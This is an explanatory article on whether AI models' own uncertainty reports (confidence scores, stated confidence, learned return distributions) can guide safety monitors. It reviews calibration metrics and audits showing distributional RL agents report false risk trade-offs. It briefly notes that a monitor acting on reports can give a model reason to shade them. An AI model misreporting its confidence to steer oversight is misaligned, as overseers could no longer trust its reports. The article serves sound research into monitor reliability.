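# Can a Model's Own Reports of Uncertainty Be Trusted for Safety Monitoring?

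## What is self-reported uncertainty, and what would a monitor use it for?

Self-reported uncertainty is an AI model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, or of how widely the results of its actions may vary. A weather service gives a similar estimate when it puts the chance of rain at 20%. Such estimates matter mainly because they could help a monitor, the person or program that watches an AI system and decides whether to let it continue, stop it, or hand the task to someone else. A model that reliably flagged its own doubtful cases would save the monitor much of the work of checking everything.

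*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two early examples of how to use a network's confidence. A network that diagnoses disease should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot tell whether the road is clear. For language models, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the options of sending a hard question to a stronger model or declining to answer it.

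### The forms a report takes

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its return is the total reward it collects from some point onwards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Standard methods estimate only the average return of each action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict the whole return distribution, using the relation

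$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma Z(X',A')$$

The return Z from taking action a in state x has the same distribution as the immediate reward R plus the return from the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ. The agent assigns probabilities to 51 fixed values of the return. At one moment in a game of Space Invaders, it put a significant probability on a return of zero for the actions that fired the laser too early and eventually lost the game. A monitor could read that probability directly from the distribution, but not from an average return.

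A classifier gives a confidence score. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's confidence is usually measured by the largest probability it assigns to any class. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of a confident mistake, in which an image network labelled a photograph "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83.14%. Language models also assign probabilities to classes. Their classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so each token they write comes with a probability.

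A language model can also give its confidence as a number when asked, which is called its stated confidence. In one question of the kind used in Confidence Bench, someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table, and the model must say where the marble is. The prompt asks for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 means a blind guess among the four options. A reply of "B, 90" is a stated confidence of 90%. Collecting it doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it can be used with the several commercial models that do not expose their token probabilities.

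A language model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can disagree. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of clinical questions with information missing, found that a Mistral model stated an average confidence of 0.998 while its token probabilities averaged 0.657. The two numbers were closer for the GPT models that had both available. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found instead that token probabilities were inflated, averaging 0.97, while stated confidence exceeded the success rate by only 0.01. Which report deserves more weight seems to depend on the model and the task, so someone has to measure it each time.

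### The simplest monitor

The simplest monitor acts when the reported risk crosses a threshold. For a confidence score or a stated confidence, the risk is one minus the number reported. For a return distribution, it could be the probability that the return falls below some floor. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the rule for a classifier h with a confidence function g and a threshold τ:

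$$\text{output } h(x) \text{ if } g(x) \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise abstain}$$

The idea dates back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. Raising τ lowers the coverage, meaning the share of cases the system handles alone. If the scores carry information, accuracy on those cases rises.

There are two natural ways to choose τ. An operator might fix a level of risk and call a human whenever the chance of failure exceeds 10%. This works only if tasks with a reported 10% chance of failure fail about 10% of the time. Or the operator might fix a budget, with enough staff to check the 50 riskiest tasks each day. In that case the reported numbers can be far from the true probabilities, as long as they rank the tasks correctly.

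### Randomness and ignorance

A report of 50% confidence can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can call a fair coin better than half the time, and more information does not help. Someone who knows no Swahili and must guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail is also at 50%, but a dictionary would give the answer.

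Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of uncertainty may not matter when an agent has to choose immediately. It matters once the agent can refuse or delay, which is most of what a monitor does. If the uncertainty comes from ignorance, the monitor can get more information or bring in someone who has it. If it comes from chance, an expert can't foresee the outcome either, so it is more useful to pick an action whose possible outcomes vary less.

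A return distribution expresses randomness, as Bellemare and colleagues state explicitly. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) add, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, that its spread does not measure how far off the agent's estimate of the average return may be. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can walk to its goal along a cliff edge, where wind has a 5% chance of knocking it off, for an average return of 4.8, or it can take a detour that always returns 4. A well-trained agent should report a spread for the cliff edge and none for the detour, and further training should not remove the cliff edge's spread.

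The difficulty comes in unfamiliar states, where the predicted spread is itself a guess. Clements and colleagues point out that the learned spread then mixes chance with ignorance. Their remedy is to train two networks, A and B, on the same targets. Each predicts a set of quantiles, which are the values that cut the return distribution into slices of equal probability. Writing $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ for the two predictions of quantile i, they estimate

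$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\, y_i^B\big)$$

Disagreement between the networks counts as uncertainty from lack of knowledge, while the spread that they all predict is attributed to randomness in the outcomes. A monitor that uses only a single return distribution has no separate signal that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

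Confidence scores and stated confidence should reflect both sources of uncertainty, since each is meant to give the probability that a particular answer is right, whatever might make it wrong. For factual questions, the doubt is mostly epistemic. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026, which anyone who stood there could answer. But a single number cannot show where the doubt comes from, and a confidence score can be high even when the model doesn't know the answer. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

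Some researchers dispute the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no process down to two hypotheses, that it always comes out yes or that it always comes out no. The learner is as uncertain as it could be if epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but almost certain if it means how many hypotheses remain. They also cite experiments in which numerical estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice both estimates tracked much the same thing. The boundary also shifts in conversation, because uncertainty about a vague request looks irreducible until the model asks what the user meant.

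*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes defining uncertainty in terms of decisions instead. A model's uncertainty is then the loss it expects, given its beliefs, from the action it thinks best, and the epistemic part is how much it expects further data to reduce that loss. More importantly for monitoring, this quantity describes the model's beliefs but doesn't show whether they are accurate, which can only be checked against real outcomes. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still useful for describing what a monitor is meant to find out, but it would be rash to build a separate alarm on each.

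### Scoring the reports against outcomes

Suppose a model attempts n tasks. For task i it reports a probability of success $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model has perfect calibration if, for every level t,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = t) = t$$

Of 100 predictions at 80%, about 80 should come true. With finite data hardly any two predictions share exactly the same p, so researchers sort them into M bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error is

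$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc is the success rate in bin $B_m$ and conf is the mean confidence there. The result shifts somewhat with the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 and Confidence Bench uses 10.

Because the ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but comparing it with the gap between mean confidence and the success rate helps. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured agents halfway through long tasks and found a mean confidence of 77.05%, a success rate of 30.77% and an ECE of 0.4629. The gap is 0.4628, almost identical to the ECE, so confidence exceeded success in practically every bin. Underconfidence in some bins would have reduced the gap but not the ECE.

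The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect. The score is also proper, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief. Let p be the probability the forecaster really holds and q the one it reports. Its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
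$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. Shading the number therefore adds exactly $(q-p)^2$ to the expected penalty. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts that Brier said when he proposed the score that forecasters could not game it. The algebra assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score and that the report does not change the outcome, and a monitor that acts on reports can break both assumptions.

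Discrimination is the ability to rank failures as riskier than successes. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading. Draw one success and one failure at random; the AUROC is the chance that the success received the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}})$$

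An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer received higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for stated confidence because it depends only on the order of the values, which is often informative even when the values themselves are inaccurate. For example, when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its average confidence on the images it got wrong was 80%, yet its AUROC was 0.93.

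The same experiment shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Only about 5% of the classifications were wrong, and when the researchers used low confidence to flag errors, the area under the precision-recall curve was 43%. This means, roughly, that more than half of the flags were false alarms across the possible thresholds.

The measures come apart most clearly in a made-up case. Take 1,000 tasks of which 350 succeed, a base rate of 35%, and a model that reports 35% every time. Its calibration is perfect: of the tasks it gives 35%, 35% succeed. Its Brier score is

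$$0.35 \times 0.65^2 + 0.65 \times 0.35^2 = 0.2275$$

and its AUROC is 0.5, because every success ties with every failure. A threshold on its reports stops either every task or none. The table sets it beside two other imaginary models on the same tasks.

| Reports | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% on every task | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 60% on half the tasks and 10% on the rest, both matching the success rates | 0 | 0.165 | 0.77 |
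| 90% on every success and 80% on every failure | 0.555 | 0.4195 | 1.00 |

A monitor with staff to check 500 tasks could use the second model's reports to check the half marked 10%, and would find 450 of the 650 failures. With the always-35% model, it could only pick tasks at random and would find about 325. The model in the bottom row has the worst Brier score of the three but ranks the tasks best. A monitor that reviewed that model's lowest scores first would find a failure with every check, while one that called a human whenever confidence dropped below 50% would never do so.

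The Brier score responds to both qualities. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out the standard way to split it. Group the predictions by their reported value $q_k$, and let $n_k$ be the size of each group and $\bar y_k$ its success rate. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n \sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar y_k)^2 + \frac1n \sum_k n_k\, \bar y_k (1 - \bar y_k)$$

The first sum is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the outcomes in each group get closer to all successes or all failures. For the model that always reports 35%, the first sum is zero and the second accounts for the whole 0.2275.

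However, Brier scores from different settings are not directly comparable. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a forecaster that always reports the base rate b scores b(1 − b). If 95% of tasks succeed, that score is 0.0475, which looks very good, but a monitor can't use the forecasts to choose which tasks to check because they are all the same. A Brier score therefore means little without the constant forecast's score on the same tasks.

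### Recalibration

Recalibration is a simple fix for reports that rank cases well but have the wrong scale. It fits a correction on a fresh set of cases with known outcomes, without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The usual choice of T is the one that makes the observed outcomes most likely, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes. Platt scaling, for yes-or-no predictions, passes the logit z through a fitted S-shaped curve, σ(az + b). Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. In one of the tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut an image network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

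Recalibration methods cannot add information about which tasks are risky. A strictly increasing map changes the scores but preserves their order, so the AUROC stays the same. Recalibrating the model that always reports 35% gives another constant. There are small exceptions to this preservation of order. The flat steps of isotonic regression can create ties, and temperature scaling may reorder inputs when there are more than two classes, although it keeps the order of the classes within each input. For example, suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.69, 0.31 and nearly 0, and another has 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. At T = 2 their top scores become about 0.60 and 0.55, so the second image becomes the more uncertain one. Rabanser and Papernot found such effects to be slight. In their tests, temperature scaling improved the ECE but left selective performance largely unchanged, whereas averaging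 five separately trained networks improved the order because it added new information.

Results from language models are consistent with this. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, a temperature of 16.5 removed the token probabilities' overconfidence, but their AUROC afterwards was a weak 0.623. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that its agents' reported confidence was useful for ranking tasks but should not be read as a probability without recalibration.

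### What trust would require

Calibration and discrimination are therefore separate requirements, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the other. Evaluators measure both on particular tasks, so a third requirement is stability under distribution shift, when the model meets cases unlike the ones it was tested on. Recalibration does not protect against this, because it assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for the fit. A fourth requirement is honest reporting, which means that neither the model's training nor its situation rewards it for giving a number other than its best estimate. Finally, the report has to be useful for the decision at hand. An accurate forecast of failure may not help if it arrives too late, or if the person called in would also have failed at the task.

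## Do learned return distributions match the spread of real outcomes?

A return distribution is easier to check than most forms of self-reported uncertainty. If the agent acts in a simulator, an evaluator can return it to the same situation thousands of times and compare the real spread of returns with the predicted one. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) did this for three standard algorithms on small video games. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) did something similar for simulated walking and running robots. Both found large errors, although Prasad also found that one of these algorithms predicted risks almost perfectly in a simple environment where the risks were clearly visible.

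### How an agent learns the distribution

Standard algorithms learn return distributions from single steps, because playing on from each situation many times and recording the totals would be very slow. They use the relation given in the previous section, called the distributional Bellman equation. After each move, the agent takes its predicted distribution for the best action in the new state, discounts it and adds the reward. Training then moves the prediction for the old state towards this target. For example, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a predicted return of 2 in the new state becomes a target of 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98 in the old one.

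The algorithms differ mainly in how they store a distribution. C51, from Bellemare and colleagues, assigns probabilities to 51 fixed returns, which ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4 in their Atari experiments. A return of 2.98 falls between two of these values, so C51 splits its probability between them, giving 55% to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2, which keeps the average at 2.98.

QR-DQN, from Dabney and colleagues, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It predicts N returns that each have probability 1/N, and the i-th return estimates the quantile at level τ = (2i − 1)/2N. For each level it compares its prediction q with a target z and pays the penalty

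$$\rho_\tau(z-q) = (z-q)\,\big(\tau - \mathbb{1}[z<q]\big)$$

where the last term is 1 if the target falls below the prediction and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.1, a target one point below the prediction costs 0.9 and a target one point above costs 0.1. These costs balance when 10% of the targets fall below q, which is what makes q the 10% quantile. In practice QR-DQN uses a version of this penalty known as the Huber quantile loss, as *QUOTA* (2018) explains. IQN, the algorithm of *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), feeds the level τ into the network as an input, so it can return the quantile at any level.

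### Why the learned spread can be wrong

The agent's training targets come from its own predictions. Bellemare and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from a standard textbook, say the agent must "learn a guess from a guess". An error in the predicted spread at one state therefore passes back to the states that lead to it.

C51's rounding shows how such errors build up. Splitting a certain return of 2.98 between 2.8 and 3.2 gives it a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.4² ≈ 0.04, although nothing about it is random. Each further step back multiplies the existing variance by 0.99² and adds a new rounding error, which averages 0.4²/6 ≈ 0.0267 if the targets fall evenly between the fixed values. Over a long game the variance v settles where

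$$v = 0.99^2\, v + 0.0267, \qquad \text{so } v \approx 1.34$$

That is a standard deviation of about 1.2 in a game with no randomness. Bellemare and colleagues saw something similar in their Atari experiments, where the predicted distributions often looked close to bell curves even though the games were deterministic. They too suspected that the discretisation was the cause.

Learning the spread is also difficult because the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, changes as it learns. Bellemare and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy, repeated exact updates converge to the true return distribution. When the agent keeps switching to whichever action has the highest predicted mean, only the means are guaranteed to converge. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, and some tie-breaking rules make the agent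 alternate between them forever. Its prediction for the preceding state then alternates between a certain 0 and an equal chance of +1 or −1, while the mean stays at 0. An agent that chooses by the mean scores equally well either way, so a good score isn't evidence that the predicted spread is right.

Mixing ignorance with randomness also hurt performance when Clements and colleagues trained agents to avoid actions with a wide spread on the cliff-edge task from the previous section. An agent that used the raw spread of its quantiles overestimated the randomness, took longer to find the safe path, and fell off more often during training than one that used the two-network estimate. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is little theory about how much learned quantiles vary when an agent has finite data, so a predicted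 quantile normally comes without an error bar.

Researchers use the term "value distribution" for two different things. Bellemare and colleagues use it for the spread of returns. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the agent's uncertainty about its average return, which shrinks as data accumulates. A monitor would behave quite differently depending on which of these it was built on.

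Finally, some training methods deliberately distort the return distribution. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses return distributions to train language models with noisy rewards. Its loss penalises a lower tail that is wider than the target's and an upper tail that is narrower. The method achieved higher average accuracy than the methods it was compared with across dialogue, mathematics and science tasks. But the loss also biases the lower tail towards understating the chance of a bad outcome.

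### Measuring a reported trade-off between two actions

Prasad's audit concentrates on comparisons between actions, because those are what a risk-averse decision depends on. A common way to make such a decision is to compare conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst share α of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \le F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)\big]$$

Here $F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the α quantile of the return Z. Suppose a safe action always returns 0.5 and a gamble returns 1.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so both have a mean of 0.5. In the worst 10% of cases, the safe action still returns 0.5 and the gamble returns −0.5. An agent that compares CVaR therefore chooses the safe action, while one that compares means ranks the two equally.

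To find the states where an agent reports such a trade-off, Prasad defines the excess Wasserstein gap between its two best actions:

$$\Delta_x = W_1(Z_1, Z_2) - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

The first term, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance between matching quantiles of the two distributions. The second is the distance between their means. In the example, the lower half of the gamble's outcomes lies 1 below the safe reward and the upper half lies 1 above it, so

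$$W_1 = \tfrac12\,|0.5 - (-0.5)| + \tfrac12\,|0.5 - 1.5| = 1$$
$$\Delta_x = 1 - |0.5 - 0.5| = 1$$

If the gamble instead pays 1.5 plus or minus 1, the average distance is still 1, but the means also differ by 1, so the gap is zero. This gamble never pays less than the safe action's 0.5, so no one with a sensible attitude to risk would prefer the safe action.

The general rule follows from the cumulative distribution functions F and G, which give the probability of a return at or below each value. Let P be the total area where F lies above G and N the area where it lies below. Then W₁ is P + N and the difference in means is |P − N|, which leaves

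$$\Delta_x = P + N - |P - N| = 2\min(P, N)$$

The gap is therefore zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. If the gap is positive, each action is better at some quantiles, so being more cautious could change which action is chosen.

### Testing the reports against simulated returns

Prasad trained agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. Each game had five training runs of QR-DQN, three of C51 and three of IQN, making 33 runs across the three games. For each run, Prasad collected 2,000 states from the trained agent's play, ranked them by the gap the agent reported, and audited 49. The audited states spanned the whole ranking but included more from the top, with 14 from the highest 2%.

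For every audited state, Prasad restored saved copies of the game and simulated 2,000 futures for each of the two best actions. In each simulation, the agent was forced to take that action first, then played normally until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed. All the variation between futures came from the game, which sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one and places new objects at random. This was Prasad's third version of the audit, because two technical errors had earlier produced convincing but wrong results.

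The audit refutes a reported trade-off if the agent's gap exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the gaps Prasad computed by resampling the simulated returns many times. Sampling noise inflates the simulated gap, which makes the test less likely to refute the agent's report. The audit confirms a trade-off if the simulated gap is larger than noise alone would produce, which Prasad estimated by comparing two halves of the returns from a single action. Both tests correct for the large number of states, holding the expected share of false findings at 10%. A trade-off can also be neither refuted nor confirmed, typically because the reported gap is too small to disprove.

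The audit refuted most of the strongest reported trade-offs. The table shows the share refuted in the top 2% of each ranking, with the share for the remaining audited states in brackets.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% (20%) | 84% (15%) | 66% (5%) |
| C51 | 81% (10%) | 95% (16%) | 57% (5%) |
| IQN | 64% (7%) | 79% (7%) | 40% (8%) |

The audit confirmed none of the 1,617 states in these runs. The clearest errors came from Breakout states where the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 futures gave exactly the same return, but QR-DQN predicted gaps of up to 0.44. These states made up 20% of its top-ranked Breakout states.

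Some of the agent's uncertainty may be justified because it sees only part of the game's state. Prasad checked this by looking separately at states where little was hidden from the agent. In those states, the share of refuted reports for QR-DQN was 80% in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. Seaquest had only one such state near the top of the ranking, too few to draw a conclusion.

Prasad also tested whether the agents at least placed their largest gaps in the right states. When he shuffled each QR-DQN run's reported gaps among its audited states, the largest were refuted 81% of the time, compared with 79% for the real placement, a difference well within chance. The correlation between reported and simulated gaps was close to zero in all three games. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because real trade-offs between the two best actions may be almost absent from these games, as the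 lack of confirmations suggests. In that case, no placement could do much better than another. The MinAtar tests show that the agents raise many false alarms, but provide little evidence about whether they would miss real risks.

More training did not lower the refutation rate. In Breakout, QR-DQN's rate was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while its score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, score and refutation rate were practically uncorrelated. Separately trained copies of an agent also reported risks in different states. For a typical top-ranked state, the other copies reproduced only 3.8% of the reported gap. The errors look like noise specific to each training run. Ranking states by gap size therefore picks out the largest errors, so the reports are least reliable in the states a monitor would check first.

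Prasad suspects that the problem comes from what all three algorithms share: targets built from the agent's own predictions, a changing policy and an approximating network. How they represent the distribution seems to matter less, since IQN has no fixed grid and still shows the problem. A further experiment supports this explanation, because the same kind of network could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly. The network therefore has enough capacity, and the usual training signal is inadequate.

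The audit also covered two QR-DQN agents that others had trained on the full Atari versions of Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout, it refuted all 14 of the strongest reports, where the reported gap averaged 0.184 and the real gap averaged 0.000. In Seaquest, the reported gaps were so small that it could refute only two of 14. These agents had trained without the randomly repeated actions that Prasad added for the test, so the spread they reported could not have come from that randomness. Prasad therefore treats this result as measuring the size of the error rather than as an independent replication.

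### Where the distributions were right

An audit might confirm nothing because its method doesn't work. To rule this out, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor with known risks. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble of 0.5 plus or minus g. The agent can see g, which varies between 0 and 2. The gap for a single step is exactly g, by the calculation above.

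QR-DQN did very well on this test. The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states (97%), and the other four had none to confirm (g = 0). The correlation between reported and real gaps was 0.92. Choosing by the learned CVaR picked the safer action in 99–100% of the states where one was clearly safer. In a harder version with gambles between 0.05 and 0.4, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every gamble size, and the correlation was 0.89.

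The audit can therefore detect real risk, and QR-DQN can learn it. It is less certain why QR-DQN succeeds in RiskyGrid but fails in MinAtar. In RiskyGrid, the agent can see how large each gamble is, and the gamble is settled within one step. In Breakout, the consequences of a move may arrive much later and depend on everything the agent does in between. Prasad has no known correct values for small risks of that kind, so it remains unclear where QR-DQN begins to fail.

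Other researchers have also found accurate distributions. Bellemare and colleagues describe a case in Pong where the exact timing of a reward depends on parts of the game's memory that the agent cannot see. Their agent's distribution had two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received, which fits the real source of the uncertainty. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a close match between learned and real return quantiles on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. However, its algorithm learns from an expert's behaviour, and the paper compares overall distributions rather than the difference between two actions in a particular state.

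### Does following the advice help?

A learned distribution is useful to a monitor if it identifies the safer action. Prasad tested this on top-ranked states where simulations showed a clear difference between actions in CVaR at the 10% level. For QR-DQN, the table compares choosing actions by the agent's learned CVaR with choosing them by its predicted mean, which ignores risk. Regret is the average loss in true CVaR compared with the best choice.

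| Game | States | Safer choice, by CVaR | Safer choice, by mean | Regret, by CVaR | Regret, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The Breakout result is compatible with the many refuted gaps in the same game. An action can have a better worst case because it is better across the whole return distribution, and the excess Wasserstein gap excludes such differences. QR-DQN may well have learned those differences while predicting trade-offs elsewhere that don't exist.

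In Seaquest the advice was worse than chance, and at the 25% level it identified the safer action only 24% of the time. The samples are small, but the result at the 25% level is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008). IQN also did better than the mean in Breakout (79% against 42%), but it did worse in Asterix (47% against 73%). For C51, choosing by the mean was better in all three games.

Prasad found no rule for telling when the signal would help and when it would mislead, short of knowing the game. If the signal were always inverted, a monitor could simply do the opposite of what it indicated. An operator could use simulation to find out when the signal misleads, but a simulator good enough for that could also be used to estimate the risks directly.

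### Ensembles, cautious training and recalibration

Prasad tried three repairs, with three training runs per game for each. The first was an ensemble, which averaged the quantiles of five networks trained on the same experience. Averaging should reduce the errors if they are partly noise, and the refutation rate for the strongest reports did fall, from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, the only confirmations in any of the MinAtar experiments. But the correlation between reported and real gaps stayed between −0.11 and 0.14.

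Training the agent to be cautious did not help. Prasad trained QR-DQN agents to choose the action with the best average over the worst 25% of predicted returns, and audited them under that same policy. The audit refuted 88–98% of their strongest reports and confirmed none. These agents still played well, so failed training does not explain the result.

The most informative test was recalibration, in which Prasad fitted an increasing map from reported to real gaps on some of the states and tested it on the rest. In RiskyGrid, this eliminated the refutations, and the corrected agent reported 98–99% of the real trade-offs. In MinAtar, the only map that lowered the refutation rate did so by shrinking the strongest reports to 12–22% of their size, after which the agent reported no trade-offs. Reporting none is nearly correct in games with so few real trade-offs, but it gives a monitor nothing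 to act on. Prasad concludes that the MinAtar agents lacked information about the real risks, which rescaling cannot supply.

Prasad also tried to identify false reports from the distribution alone. The best available warning sign that a reported trade-off was false was a large reported gap. A classifier that used 13 features of the distribution's shape did no better than one that used only the size of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.92 for both.

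### The mean and the spread can fail separately

The excess Wasserstein gap subtracts the difference in means, so it cannot show whether the whole distribution is too high or too low. To measure that also, Haußmann and Kandemir trained agents for a million steps on tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, froze the agents' policies, and recorded the agents' actual returns. They calculated the fraction of returns that fell inside the central 80% interval of the predicted distribution, which would be 0.80 for a well-calibrated agent.

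On HalfCheetah, the intervals contained almost none of the real returns. The table shows results for IQN, Haußmann and Kandemir's own method (SVDRL), MD3QN, and energy MMD. The last two store a set of equally likely returns. The second column of figures shows the same count after the predicted mean is aligned with the real mean.

| Method | Returns inside the 80% interval | With the means aligned | Predicted spread ÷ real spread |
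|---|---|---|---|
| IQN | 0.05 | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| MD3QN | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| Energy MMD | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| SVDRL | 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.36 |

The intervals are too wide, but their coverage is almost zero because they are in the wrong place. Coverage that low would normally suggest intervals that are far too narrow. For example, suppose the real returns follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an agent predicts a curve twice as wide, centred 4.5 too low. Its 80% interval runs from about −7.1 to −1.9 and catches roughly 3% of the returns. The same interval would catch 99% if it were centred correctly. These figures are close to IQN's.

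Haußmann and Kandemir trace the error in the mean to a common training technique. The agent keeps two networks that predict returns and learns from the lower of the two estimates, which biases the predictions. This bias doesn't necessarily affect the agent's choices, because an error that affects all actions equally leaves their order unchanged. But it would make a monitor useless if the monitor called for help whenever the predicted return fell below a fixed threshold. On HalfCheetah, where all the predictions were too low, such a monitor would call for help constantly.

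The direction of the errors also varies. On Walker2d, another simulated robot, one configuration of SVDRL overestimated the mean return by 100 points and predicted only two-thirds of the real spread, so the same monitor could have missed danger. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the predicted spread was 3 to 22 times too wide, depending on the method. The predicted spreads were most accurate on the four-legged Ant, where the main configurations ranged from 0.74 to 1.52 times the real spread, but even there the raw intervals contained at most 27% of the returns.

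An operator could recalibrate such intervals on fresh runs by shifting and narrowing them. This would improve coverage but not the ranking of states by risk, where Prasad's agents failed. The two sets of measurements complement each other because an agent can have good overall coverage and still predict false differences between actions, or predict those differences accurately and still get the absolute returns wrong.

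### Rare disasters

Safety monitoring is often concerned with outcomes that are very bad and very unlikely, and the storage format limits how accurately a model can represent them. A method that stores a distribution as M equally likely returns cannot represent a nonzero probability smaller than 1/M. With the 51 quantiles that Prasad used for QR-DQN, that minimum is about 2%, so a disaster with a probability of 0.5% is either missing from the prediction or appears about four times too likely.

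Haußmann and Kandemir tested learned return distributions on a catastrophe that had a probability of 0.5% and followed two steps after a risky choice. Methods that stored 128 returns typically misjudged this probability by a factor of more than 100. SVDRL, which also learns a smooth density and can draw any number of samples from it, was typically off by about 17%. The best of the other methods came close to that once it stored 2,048 returns. But SVDRL made the catastrophe's range of outcomes much too wide, by a factor of 13 to 15 in one check, and its sampling method failed in a game whose returns took only a few distinct values.

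### How far the findings reach

Prasad alone carried out the audit of trade-offs between actions, which covers three algorithms on three small games and two pretrained agents on full Atari. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication yet. A replication would be cheap, since the whole set of audits cost less than $9 in computing time and Prasad has released the code, the trained agents and the raw returns. The most useful next test would probably be to audit a full-scale Atari agent trained with the same randomness it faces in the audit. Prasad names the lack of such a test as the main gap.

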